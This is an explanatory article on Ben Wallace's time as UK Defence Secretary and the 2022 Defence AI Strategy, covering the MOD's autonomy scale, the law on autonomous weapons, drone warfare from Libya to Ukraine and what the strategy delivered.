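# Ben Wallace on the UK Defence AI Strategy and autonomy in warfare

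## Ben Wallace, his office and the language of military autonomy

Ben Wallace is a British Conservative politician and former army officer who was Secretary of State for Defence (Defence Secretary) from July 2019 to August 2023. He headed the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs the UK's armed forces, during the evacuation of Kabul and the first eighteen months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 the MOD published the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Defence AI Strategy), its first plan for adopting artificial intelligence across defence, with a foreword signed by Wallace. Alongside it, the MOD issued *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement on the ethics of military AI and on autonomous weapons.

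Wallace had been arguing for drones and new technology since 2020, but the strategy was a departmental document rather than his personal programme. Telling his views from the department's takes some knowledge of how the MOD works. The terms used for military technology also differ in meaning, since drones are not always autonomous and some autonomous machines are not weapons.

### Wallace's career

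Wallace served in the Scots Guards, an infantry regiment, from 1991 to 1998 and reached the rank of captain. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Ben Wallace*, lists service in Northern Ireland, Germany, Cyprus and Central America. After a term in the Scottish Parliament, he worked from 2003 to 2005 as an overseas business development director at QinetiQ, a defence technology company that the government had formed in 2001 from its own research agency. His job was to find customers for emerging technology, mainly foreign governments and their intelligence and security agencies.

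Wallace entered the House of Commons in 2005. According to UK Parliament's *Mr Ben Wallace*, he was the Home Office minister for security from 17 July 2016 to 24 July 2019, a period that included the terrorist attacks of 2017 and the Salisbury poisoning. He became defence secretary immediately afterwards and served under Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak until 31 August 2023. The government's page on the *Secretary of State for Defence* lists four successors: Grant Shapps, John Healey, Dan Jarvis and, from July 2026, Wes Streeting. They are responsible for what the MOD has done about AI since Wallace left.

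In October 2024 Wallace became a partner in Boka Capital, part of a group that invests in defence and aerospace companies. In its *Advice Letter* on the post, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments said he planned to run his own fund and buy minority stakes in British, American and European companies, including makers of AI, sensors and software for defence and security. The parent company, Boka Group Holdings, had controlling stakes in two firms with MOD contracts, Adarga and ALL.SPACE. Wallace told the committee that he would have nothing to do with either.

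The committee thought it unlikely that anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office. Wallace had no contact with Boka while he was a minister, and the MOD raised no concerns. But the committee saw a broad overlap between the fund and his old responsibilities, and barred him from lobbying the UK government on Boka's behalf for two years after he left office, until August 2025. The interest has no bearing on what he said as a minister, but it is relevant to his later remarks, because his fund buys into military AI companies and he stands to gain if governments spend more on military AI.

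Wallace took a second role in October 2024, as senior adviser at CTRD Ltd, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Wallace, Ben* (2024). Civil Service World covered the appointment in *Ben Wallace to advise Saudi Arabian government on defence reform*. In 2025 he took a paid position on the board of Advanced Innergy Holdings, a materials technology company, and the committee wrote a separate *Advice Letter* about it.

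### What a Defence Secretary decides

The Prime Minister appoints the Defence Secretary, who sits in Cabinet and answers to Parliament for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the armed forces. The MOD's *How Defence Works* (2020) describes the arrangements Wallace worked under. He approved Defence Strategic Direction, which turns national security policy into tasks for the forces. He chaired the Defence Board, the department's main board, and divided responsibilities among his four junior ministers. British forces carried out operations only on ministers' authority. Wallace did not settle the largest questions alone, since the Prime Minister has the final say on national security policy and Cabinet decisions bind every minister.

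Officials and officers below Wallace made many of the decisions. The Permanent Secretary, the MOD's top civil servant, was his principal policy adviser and answered personally to Parliament for how the department used its money. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, gave him military advice and named the commander for an operation. Most equipment proposals came from the Navy, the Army, the Air Force and Strategic Command, which looks after shared capabilities such as cyber and intelligence. Each managed its own budget within limits set by head office. The Investment Approvals Committee, under the director general for finance, decided on major purchases and advised ministers on them. A Defence Secretary who wanted more drones could set the direction and press for funding, but other people wrote the requirement and ran the project.

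Responsibility for AI was even more scattered. The MOD wrote in the strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, created in 2018 before Wallace became Defence Secretary, set policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The Defence AI Centre, which began work in April 2022, was the focal point for research, development and technical questions. The services and their equipment programmes handled most of the delivery.

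Wallace's procurement minister, Jeremy Quin, announced the strategy to MPs on 15 June 2022, telling the Commons in *2022 Statement on Defence AI* that he was pleased to publish it. Wallace could change what went out in the department's name. In an interview from November 2021, Kate Proctor, in *Remembering the past, fighting for the future*, reported that the MOD's reply to a parliamentary report on women in the forces would be three months late, largely because he was unhappy with the draft. That is weak evidence about the AI strategy, most of which reads like the work of officials. His speeches and interviews are the best guide to what he thought, followed by the foreword. The rest of the strategy is policy for which he was answerable.

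The MOD has since reorganised. According to its web page for *How Defence Works*, reforms that took effect on 31 March 2025 put a new leadership "Quad" under the ministers, made up of the Permanent Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, a National Armaments Director and a Chief of Defence Nuclear.

### AI, automation and autonomy

The MOD uses "AI" for a group of general-purpose technologies that can let machines do tasks that normally require human intelligence, especially when the machines learn those tasks from data. Its example is a planning tool that soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out in May 2021. The tool used machine learning to process information on terrain and surroundings and produce plans, but it did not steer vehicles or fire weapons. The MOD reported that the tool planned much faster than the human team and that its plans were at least as good. The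 MOD called this the first use of AI on a British Army operation, though it took place during an annual exercise.

Automation is the use of a system for a task that would normally need human input, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft at a set height. An autonomous system goes further by deciding and acting towards a goal, within set limits, without step-by-step human instruction. One example is the ATLAS ground vehicle, an MOD research project, whose software uses imagery to identify passable ground, plans a route and drives along it. The vehicle can navigate without GPS.

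In practice the two shade into each other. A parliamentary briefing that Wired-Gov's *Automation in military operations* summarises treats them as points on a spectrum, which runs according to how closely people supervise the system. The MOD divides that spectrum into five steps:

1. Human operated: a person does the work.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps the operator.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
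4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, and the system carries it out under supervision and in specified conditions.
5. Highly autonomous: the system makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined.

The same strategy describes nano uncrewed air systems, small reconnaissance drones that usually weigh less than 200 grams and carry a video camera and thermal imaging so that soldiers can look round a corner or over a wall. The operator can steer the drone directly, which puts it at step one of the scale, or at step two if the autopilot helps keep it steady. The operator can also set a path in advance for the drone to follow. The MOD describes this as flying "autonomously", but by its own wording it is step three, a pre-set task that the operator starts.

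The higher steps would need a more capable drone. At step four, the operator might tell it to search a treeline and then watch it do so under conditions agreed in advance. At step five, the operator would ask only for the positions of any vehicles in a wood, and the software would work out where to fly and for how long. The word "autonomous" in an MOD document can therefore refer to any step from the middle of the scale upwards, so readers should check which one it means.

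The scale measures how much a machine does unaided, not how much harm it can do. In 2017 Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. The MOD thought that such systems might only steer by GPS points to a target somebody had already picked. That would put them at step three, the same step as the nano drone, while a supply truck could reach step five without carrying a weapon. One machine can also be at different steps for different jobs, such as flying itself while a person makes every decision about its weapons. The MOD did not set a point on the scale beyond which a system becomes unacceptable. It wrote that the right level of oversight would vary with the design, the mission and the context.

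A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies from a distance. The familiar British example is the Reaper, which the Royal Air Force used over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Its crew flew it by satellite link from a ground station and decided when to fire. An autonomous drone chooses at least some of its own actions. Public argument often confuses the two, and Wallace's explanation of drone swarms to Proctor shows how easily this happens. He described sending dozens of little drones to confuse an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles, instead of an expensive fighter with people aboard. His point was about cost and pilots' lives. One person can hardly steer dozens of drones by hand, so a swarm probably needs some autonomy in flight, but his description doesn't require the drones to choose what to attack.

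### Where the person stands

The most important part of a weapon's autonomy is how each attack is linked to a human decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve every attack before it happens, as was the case with Reaper strikes.

A person may instead supervise the weapon. The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile and fires at it, while an operator watches and can stop the gun. Many writers call this a human *on* the loop. Supervision is worth less when the operator has little time to intervene, as when a missile is a few seconds away.

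With some weapons, people only set limits in advance. Users of Israel's Harpy choose the area and the kind of target before launch. The Harpy then flies there, searches for enemy radar signals and, when it finds a radar, dives onto it without further approval. The British standard of 2022, "context-appropriate human involvement", can cover such limits as well as live supervision.

*Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), from the government's own ethics advisers at the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, lists the unpredictability of AI, a possible loss of human control and "responsibility gaps" among the problems. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does something unlawful and no person took the decision in a way that would let a court hold them to account. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called human control essential both for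 moral agency and for compliance with the law, in a statement reproduced in Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee was referring to control over a system's *deployment*, however, which is a looser demand than approval of each attack.

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* uses a common definition, a system that can select, detect and engage targets with little or no human intervention. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that most states at the UN define it either as a weapon that needs no further human intervention after launch, or as one that is autonomous in selecting and engaging targets. An explosive boat on a fixed GPS course meets only the first of these two definitions because it does not select targets, while Harpy meets both.

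The Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition, as UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare* reported. The government was still resisting in April 2024, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The speaker complained that the lack of a definition let ministers assert that the UK had no fully autonomous systems and did not intend to develop any. The complaint is fair, since nobody can check that assertion without knowing what would count as fully autonomous.

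### The law of armed conflict and Article 36

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how people may fight once a war has begun. Attackers must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. For example, a commander who could lawfully strike an ammunition truck on an empty road might not be allowed to strike the same truck outside a crowded hospital.

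Image-recognition software might identify the truck in both places, but weighing the harm against the advantage is a judgement the law requires people to make. A commander who sets limits and then lets a weapon search has to make that judgement beforehand, for everything the weapon could plausibly encounter. This may be manageable for ten minutes over open sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a day over a city. Tighter limits on area, time and type of target allow a commander to honestly claim to have foreseen more.

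A separate legal check comes much earlier, before a weapon reaches the forces. In 1998 the UK ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They may approve a weapon with conditions, such as for use at sea but not in towns. Australia, a close ally of the UK, applies the duty broadly. In *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) describe a commitment to review all new means and methods of warfare so that weapons stay within acceptable systems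 of control.

Article 36 has weaknesses as a safeguard. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not oblige it to publish the result. It is also unsettled how far the duty covers software that only recommends targets to a person. Systems that keep learning are harder to review, because a review assesses a weapon as it is at the time. The MOD acknowledged in the strategy that AI systems might continue to learn and change their behaviour after deployment, and accepted that testing would have to continue throughout a system's lifetime. Legal review would have to continue too, because a weapon that has learned from new data may no longer behave as it did when lawyers approved it.

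## Why Wallace wanted drones and AI: his argument from Libya to Ukraine

Wallace set out his case for drones and AI in speeches between July 2020 and July 2023. He argued that rivals were gaining on Britain with cheap, inventive weapons, that modern sensors had made it deadly to be seen, and that forces needed to process information and decide faster. He concluded that Britain had to move money from older equipment into cyber, AI, robotics and autonomy. At first, his evidence came mainly from Turkey's drone campaigns in Libya and Syria. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then tested his argument much more severely.

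### Turkish drones in Libya and Syria

Turkey began using the Bayraktar TB2, an armed Turkish drone, in Libya in mid-2019. In *Defence Secretary keynote speech at the Air and Space Power Conference 2020*, Wallace (2020) described how TB2s scouted front lines and supply bases there. In July 2019 they struck an airfield at Jufrah, destroying command posts and two transport aircraft.

He then turned to Syria, where Turkey had attacked government forces in Idlib province in early 2020 after an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers. Citing unnamed "reports", Wallace said the government side had lost 3,000 soldiers, 151 tanks, eight helicopters, three drones, three fighter jets and eight air defence systems. If "only half of these claims" were true, he said, the implications were "game changing".

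His list matches, almost word for word, a passage in *The fight for Syria's skies* (Bakeer, 2020), published four months earlier. The numbers come from the Turkish defence ministry, which was not a neutral party. Eurasia Diary's *Turkey neutralizes 3000 regime elements in Idlib Syria* reported the ministry's count of 3,136 people "neutralized" and the same 151 tanks. Turkish officials use "neutralized" for people who surrendered or were captured, as well as for the dead. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, put the deaths in the first three days at several hundred.

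Mitzer, Oliemans and colleagues (2020) counted only losses visible in photographs or video. They listed 37 destroyed tanks and 13 captured by rebels. The half of the Turkish claim that Wallace referred to would be about 75 tanks. Their list is a minimum, because many wrecks go unphotographed, but it falls short of that number. The aircraft losses are poor evidence that drones were effective. The two military helicopters on the list were shot down by shoulder-fired missiles in mid-February, before the Turkish operation began, and the Middle East Institute thought that Turkish F-16s had shot down two of the jets.

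The drones still did a great deal of damage. Mitzer and colleagues credited the TB2 with most of the destroyed tanks, all 26 artillery pieces and two Pantsirs, Russian-made vehicles designed to shoot down such drones. Turkey lost at least four drones in eight days, according to Janes' *Turkish UAVs played leading role in Idlib battle*, but no pilots with them. Bakeer gave much of the credit to KORAL, a Turkish electronic warfare system that jams and deceives enemy radar.

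The TB2's low cost interested Wallace most. In *Defence Secretary's speech on defence reform*, given in December 2020 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, he argued that Turkey could not get into advanced foreign programmes, so its engineers had innovated, as Britain's used to. The result was a drone affordable enough for commanders to "tolerate some attrition". He now credited the TB2 with destroying "hundreds of armoured vehicles" in Syria, Libya and elsewhere, and no longer included his earlier caution about halving the claims.

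None of this involved much autonomy. The TB2 is a remotely piloted drone, like the Reaper, and its missiles had semi-active laser seekers, which home in on a laser spot that must be kept on the target. Idlib was therefore a good argument for buying cheap drones, but little evidence for machines that make their own decisions. Wallace conflated the two in his July speech. After talking about machine learning, AI and quantum computing, he said that this was why Britain had just signed a £65 million contract for its first Protector, which he then correctly described as "a remotely piloted aircraft".

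### Being found and deciding faster

"If you can be found, you can be killed," Wallace said in July 2020. He expected "hiding and finding" to be central to future battles. In December he gave an example from eastern Ukraine, where Russia was already combining traditional artillery with drones that spotted for the guns. Even without weapons or advanced software, a spotting drone can show gunners where their shells are landing so that they can correct their aim.

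AI is needed because so many drones produce more pictures than people can look at. In his foreword to the 2022 Ministry of Defence strategy, Wallace imagined a soldier whose portable device used footage from "hundreds of small drones" to recommend courses of action. Software that picks out the vehicles in that footage can shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. In June 2021, Wallace told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain needed to analyse information and make decisions faster (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He said better data processing would allow this while leaving the decision to fire with a person.

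The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a competitive age* (March 2021), stated that future conflicts might be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy of the AI solutions". Wallace was more careful in his foreword, writing that old capabilities were not necessarily redundant and that new technologies were "not always relevant".

### Moving the money in 2021

Wallace had called in July 2020 for a shift from "Industrial Age to Information Age capabilities". When he launched a science and technology strategy later that year, he said Britain was in a "very real race" with its adversaries, Forces News' *Defence Secretary* reported. He could fund this shift through the Command Paper. The government had agreed to spend £188 billion on defence over four years, an increase of £24 billion.

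Of that, the MOD committed at least £6.6 billion to research and development in areas ranging from space to directed-energy weapons, not just AI. It put a further £2 billion or more over four years into the Future Combat Air System, a planned family of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous aircraft that would include swarming drones. It also set aside over £60 million for a programme on future testing, in which it was starting to consider how to test AI and novel weapons.

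The MOD gave AI its own page in the paper. The ministry expected AI and autonomy to speed up decisions, extend the range of its forces and increase their numbers, save money and take people out of "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. It promised an AI strategy and a defence AI centre, and warned about others' "unscrupulous and unprincipled" use of AI.

To help pay for all this, the MOD planned to:

- upgrade 148 Challenger tanks and retire the rest
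- cancel the upgrade of the Warrior infantry vehicle, which would serve until the new Boxer replaced it around the middle of the decade
- retire the oldest Typhoon fighters, the Hercules transport aircraft and two frigates
- retire the E-3D Sentry radar aircraft in 2021, with three E-7 Wedgetails due in 2023
- cut the army's trained full-time strength to 72,500 by 2025.

Few of these changes would replace crews with robots. The clearest example was at sea, where automated mine-hunting systems were to take over from the navy's minehunters. Newer crewed machines were to replace most of the old ones, and some would have no direct replacement.

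Wallace justified the plan to MPs with the same wars. He said in *Defence Secretary oral statement on the Defence Command Paper* that fighting in Libya, Syria and the Caucasus had "shown the vulnerability of armour". He wanted more surveillance drones, as well as more electronic warfare and air defence. This was a sensible reading of Idlib, where the Syrian army's main problem was that it could not defend itself against air attack.

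### The test in Ukraine

For a few weeks in 2022 the TB2 seemed to prove Wallace right. Its recorded hits in Ukraine included five tanks, six towed guns and six naval vessels, according to Defense News' *Are the once vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (2023). The Russians had made this easier. RUSI analysts quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025) found that Russian air defenders had orders for the first few days to treat everything in the sky as friendly, because their commanders feared shooting down their own side.

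In his May 2022 *Speech by Defence Secretary on Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Wallace said the sheer amount of Ukrainian drone footage suggested to him that the Russians lacked wider air defence and counter-drone systems. He meant this as a criticism of Russia's generals, but it was also a reason not to generalise from those weeks of fighting to a war against a better-defended enemy.

Russia's air defences then improved, which made the TB2 harder to use, since it works where such defences have already been weakened. When the fighting moved to the Donbas, the air power specialist Justin Bronk said in RUSI's *Battle for drone supremacy in struggle for control of Donbas region* that Ukraine would use its TB2s sparingly. By autumn 2023 Volodymyr Valiukh, a Ukrainian intelligence colonel, did not want to call the TB2 useless but found it "hard to find situations where to use them" (Kizilov, 2023,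 *Bayraktar drones become less efficient on front due to improved air defence*). The TB2 later reappeared in the south, which Mind.ua's *Forbes* took as a sign that Ukraine had weakened the air defences there.

In *TB2 Bayraktar*, Péria-Peigne (2023) disagreed with observers, including a British defence minister, who had called the aircraft a "game changer". He judged it "capable but limited", with a correspondingly low price, which he considered useful because a tactical drone in Ukraine lasted only about ten sorties.

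Wallace was right about the value of cheap drones, although machines smaller than the TB2 showed it better. Bronk pointed out that a shop-bought quadcopter with a camera could bring inaccurate artillery onto a target within two or three rounds. RUSI later estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. In 2021 the MOD planned a fleet of 16 Protectors. Protector is a much larger aircraft with a different job, so the comparison is a little unfair, but an air force planning for so few drones is not yet set up for this sort of war.

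The same RUSI research found roughly one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. This is a better argument for autonomy than anything in Libya or Syria. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can navigate or complete its task alone needs that link less. By July 2023 Wallace was saying that electronic warfare had moved up his list of priorities.

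His claim about hiding and finding held up best. That month he told MPs about a Ukrainian corps commander who had nearly 1,000 cheap drones available each day and might have 80 or 90 in the air at once.

The evidence on speed is more mixed. Forces News reported that software from the American company Palantir was behind the AI in almost all of Ukraine's artillery targeting systems. It combines reports from drones, radar, thermal cameras and human sources, and gives commanders a choice of targets. This is close to what Wallace had imagined, because people still make the choice. But faster targeting did not bring a quick victory, since Russia adapted too. Wallace blamed Russia's failure at Kyiv on bad preparation, poor planning, inadequate equipment and corruption, rather than slow computers. Many Russian vehicles carried paper maps from the 1980s, and he did fault the generals for the lack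 of digital systems. But he also said that the troops had not learned their mission until they crossed the border, and AI would not have fixed that.

### Back to artillery

In June 2022, the month the MOD published its AI strategy, Wallace gave an army audience a speech with a rather different emphasis. In *Defence Secretary Speech at RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2022*, Wallace (2022) said the country could not protect people "with just transformation strategies and glossy equipment brochures". He asked how long Britain's armoured brigades would last against artillery that outranged theirs by tens of kilometres. He complained of "hollowed-out formations" and of tanks and ships without spares or ammunition.

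That December he called British artillery systems "hopelessly out of date", Nicholls reports in *War shows Army needs new missile systems, says Wallace*. In a July 2023 interview for the BBC's *Ben Wallace*, he said artillery had fallen from 35% of the army at the end of the Second World War to roughly 8%. For about 50 years a standard 155mm gun had been able to fire 22 to 25 kilometres, and he expected the new generation to reach 60. He had decided to replace the army's old guns with the Swedish Archer.

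Wallace said in the June speech that Ukraine had proved many of the Command Paper's assumptions. His examples were the training of Ukrainian soldiers with anti-tank missiles and the army's plans for long-range artillery and electronic warfare. He did not mention AI. He had a point about artillery, because the MOD had already planned in 2021 to spend more than £800 million on new guns and more than £250 million on rocket launchers and missiles over ten years. But that was about £80 million a year for the guns, compared with at least £500 million a year for the future combat aircraft.

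Artillery also fits his earlier argument, because a cheap drone that finds a tank is of little use if the nearest gun cannot reach the tank.

### The Refresh of July 2023

Wallace told the BBC that Ukraine had "tragically become a battle lab" and that Britain would be foolish not to learn from it. The revised Command Paper, known as the Refresh, came out on 18 July 2023. Presenting it to the Commons, Wallace (2023) stood by the 2021 plan but said "we must get there faster". He announced no major new ships, aircraft or vehicles.

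Wallace mostly changed the pace of procurement and the reserves behind the front line. The government put £2.5 billion into stockpiles. New equipment programmes would have at most five years to deliver, or three if they were digital. Wallace preferred upgradable equipment that was 80% right over a perfect design that arrived obsolete. He also wanted to work with regulators to speed up trials of new technology. He had learned from Ukraine that there was a trade-off between "assurance levels and operational impact", although he noted that anyone flying drones over people in peacetime Britain must meet a higher standard than an army at war.

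Wallace made science and technology his second priority, after people. The MOD had promised £6.6 billion for research in 2021, and he said it was now investing "significantly more" in technologies such as AI, quantum and robotics, but he gave MPs no new total. John Healey, his Labour opponent, replied that the research money was an old promise and that it was hard to tell what had changed. Wallace also spoke of "£100 solutions that can stop £100 million threats". The million-to-one ratio is a slogan, but he had taken the idea behind it, that cheap weapons can stop expensive ones, from the TB2.

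The biggest change was in how much risk Wallace would accept. In 2021 the MOD had planned to retire equipment before its replacements arrived. He told the BBC that this was "something I don't want to risk any more".

### The dispute over a smaller army

Critics thought Wallace had used technology to excuse having fewer soldiers, and he had given them reason to. In March 2021 he told MPs that thanks to technology and easier deployment "greater effect can be delivered by fewer people", and that he had "therefore" decided to cut the army from 76,500 to 72,500. Derek Twigg, a Labour MP, later spoke of a cut of 10,000, which is about right if measured from the official strength of 82,000, a level the army had not reached for years.

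At the June 2021 hearing, Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the Defence Committee, objected on military grounds that drones could not hold ground, keep warring factions apart or help after a natural disaster. Wallace answered by describing a visit to Ukrainian trenches in the Donbas, where portable cameras did work that had needed a soldier every few metres when he was in the army. "You still need people," he added, but perhaps "a few less".

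The war made this harder to defend. In January 2023 Wallace himself said the army could not field a war-fighting division of 10,000 troops, according to Breaking Defense's *With an eye on Ukraine head of British Army says mass is still indispensable* (2023). In June General Sir Patrick Sanders, the head of the army, argued in a speech that "Mass is still indispensable", as quoted in RUSI's *Defence secretary calls for greater share of UK spending on military* (2023). Sanders was not against modernisation, and compared some of the army's vehicles to "rotary dial telephones in an iPhone age".

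When John Baron, a Conservative MP and former infantryman, raised the size of the army in July 2023, Wallace again said that cheap drones and accurate artillery let fewer people dominate more ground, though he conceded that somebody ultimately had to take it. But he now argued mainly about money. He said there was no point in having "huge numbers without a defence budget to match", because soldiers without proper vehicles and equipment would die. He thought 73,000 regulars were enough for the threats at the time, with reserves bringing the army to over 100,000, and he did not rule out a larger force later.

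The argument about equipment is a good one, and Wallace had held it since before Ukraine, but it was not the reason he put first in 2021. The critics are also right about the timing, because the cut in soldiers had a date while much of the technology meant to make up for it was still in development. In 2023 Wallace decided that he could no longer risk such gaps in equipment, but he left the cut in soldiers unchanged.

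### How far Britain had got by 2026

In June 2026 the MOD set up a taskforce to bring AI into front-line use. At the same time the Defence Secretary sent a memo telling staff across the department to treat AI with more urgency and remove barriers to its safe adoption, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The need for the memo suggests that the department had not moved quickly enough, although it had called it "imperative that we move quickly" in 2021.

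The Chief of the Defence Staff by then was Richard Knighton, who had sat beside Wallace as an air marshal at the June 2021 hearing. He said in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* that the side that adopted technology faster than its opponent would win. He gave the taskforce four priorities, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*: intelligence fusion, electronic warfare, automated military planning and AI-enabled drone swarms. The MOD has been developing a Digital Targeting Web to connect the forces' weapons and share battlefield data, and has worked with Palantir on tools already tested in Ukraine.

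The army, meanwhile, was moving towards a "20-40-40" system. Forces News described the aim as drawing 20% of its fighting power from crewed heavy equipment such as tanks, 40% from drones and other autonomous machines cheap enough to lose, and 40% from high-volume firepower. Wallace had reached a similar position in 2023, with drones and artillery working together. In mid-2026 the head of the army was still telling his soldiers they "must pivot" to the 20-40-40 system.

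## What the 2022 Defence AI Strategy promised and what was delivered

*AI Summit 2022* (Wodecki, 2022) reports that Jeremy Quin, Wallace's procurement minister, launched the Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022 with a recorded message from the Falklands, calling it "essentially a road map to build on current successes". Wallace's contribution to the document was the foreword.

The MOD wanted to become, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". Quin repeated that aim in his written statement to MPs, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022). It would be hard to tell whether the MOD had achieved it. Keith Dear, a former RAF officer, told the Defence Committee's inquiry that the department had no formal way even to compare Britain's defence AI sector with those of its allies or adversaries. The inquiry's report, *Developing AI capacity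 and expertise in UK defence* (2025), is the fullest public check on what became of the strategy.

### Wallace's foreword

Wallace began with Ukraine, where Russia had brought back "industrial-age warfare" after years of hostile activity short of war. He argued that British forces had to be ready for both, and that AI was essential to modernising them. Besides the soldier with the drone footage, he imagined autonomous supply and combat vehicles, directed-energy weapons that detected targets fast enough to protect ships, and software that defended networks against cyber attack.

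Wallace accepted that military AI raised "profound issues", but thought people too often spoke of AI only as a threat. He asked readers to think about the AI-enabled devices they had at home and consider whether Britain shouldn't use "the same technology to defend ourselves and our values".

This comparison is fair for some of his examples. Paul Lincoln, then the MOD's second permanent secretary, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in March 2024 that the code for a driverless car would be very similar to the code in a military autonomous vehicle. The comparison is also fair for software that schedules repairs or sorts satellite images, because a person can usually catch a mistake before it hurts anyone.

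Wallace's comparison with household AI doesn't hold for weapons. A smart speaker that mishears its owner plays the wrong song, but a target detector that makes a mistake can kill somebody, and the enemy has every reason to fool it. Civilians near a target also have no say in the weapon, while householders choose their devices. The Defence AI Strategy makes part of this case later on, warning that defence might have to accept fewer failures than commercial users do, and that adversaries would try to "poison" the data from which military AI learns. Wallace's comparison is a reasonable answer to people who want no AI in the armed forces, but it doesn't help decide whether a weapon should choose its own targets.

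### Four objectives and two kinds of AI

The Ministry of Defence set itself four objectives:

- turn defence into an "AI ready" organisation
- adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage
- strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security
- shape the development of AI around the world to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The MOD used "AI ready" to mean, roughly, having the people, data, computing power and rules to use AI widely. It gave each part of defence five questions to ask itself, with no pass mark for any of them. The questions were whether it had worked out where AI was the right solution; whether it had the culture, leadership and skills to act quickly on what the software produced; whether it had usable data and was still collecting more; whether it had enough computing power; and whether it could build, test and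 update its models fast enough.

The MOD admitted that its data were "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". Developers can't easily train software to recognise a tank if the photographs are unlabelled and stored on systems they can't access.

Lincoln gave MPs a working definition of readiness in 2024, calling it the "tipping point" at which the MOD could move AI from specialist users to widespread adoption. That describes the result the MOD wanted, but a commander could not use it to judge whether a unit was ready.

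The MOD also sorted AI by how mature it was. "AI Now" meant technology that already worked and needed little or no change for military use, such as tools for personnel management, maintenance and intelligence analysis. Local teams would choose and buy most of it. Project SPOTTER is close to this category. It trains neural networks to find particular objects in classified satellite images. The software monitors sites around the clock and helps analysts decide which images to look at first.

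"AI Next" was research on future military capabilities. The MOD expected to run it centrally, at least at first, because its technical and policy risks were higher.

The division soon became outdated. Palantir told the Defence Committee that other armed forces and private companies were already using several of the "AI Next" capabilities. Faculty, a British AI company, thought large language models had made some of the strategy's assumptions obsolete. Both companies sell AI to governments and benefit when governments feel a sense of urgency, but the committee agreed that parts of the strategy were out of date.

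### Human-machine teaming

The MOD's default approach was "human-machine teaming", in which machines do fast analysis and people make the judgements and remain responsible. Officials wrote that machines were "good at doing things right" and people were "good at doing the right things".

One example is the planning tool that the army tried in May 2021 during Exercise Spring Storm, alongside the British-led NATO battlegroup. The MOD and its industrial partners built it partly with supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have already labelled. The tool only supported planning, and commanders decided what to do with the results. It could run in the cloud or independently, which is useful for a headquarters that might lose its connection.

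Spring Storm is a good illustration of teaming but rather weak evidence that it works. In the strategy, the MOD claimed that the tool was faster than the human team but gave no planning times, and it did not explain who had judged the plans, or how.

The MOD promised not to "simplistically assume that AI inherently reduces workforce requirements". A year earlier, Wallace had justified a smaller army partly by saying that technology let fewer people achieve more. The MOD's position was more cautious, but the two are compatible, since AI might reduce the number of people needed for one job and increase it for another.

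Some of the machines were much more autonomous than the planning tool. In Project Wilton, a £25 million Royal Navy system of three mine-hunting boats, one controller sets the objective. The boats then revise their plan as they find new threats, and give new tasks to any craft that is free. That is close to the top of the MOD's scale of autonomy, though the targets are mines. Lincoln told MPs that by March 2024 the navy was using autonomous boats to hunt mines around Bahrain.

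### Who was in charge

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which made policy, answered to the second permanent secretary. The Defence AI Centre brought together experts from the MOD's digital, science and equipment organisations. It was to provide common tools, write technical guidance and run some shared projects. The two units jointly managed "strategic coherence", but there was still no single person or body responsible for AI.

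The centre's head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier. Some industry witnesses did not know where the centre was based or whether it had premises, and the trade body techUK could not tell whether the centre had the authority to direct the services' own AI centres.

At the March 2024 hearing, the chair asked who was in charge of it all. James Cartlidge, by then the procurement minister, replied that the Secretary of State was ultimately responsible and that Lincoln was in charge day to day. John Spellar, a Labour MP, pointed out that AI could only be a small part of Lincoln's job.

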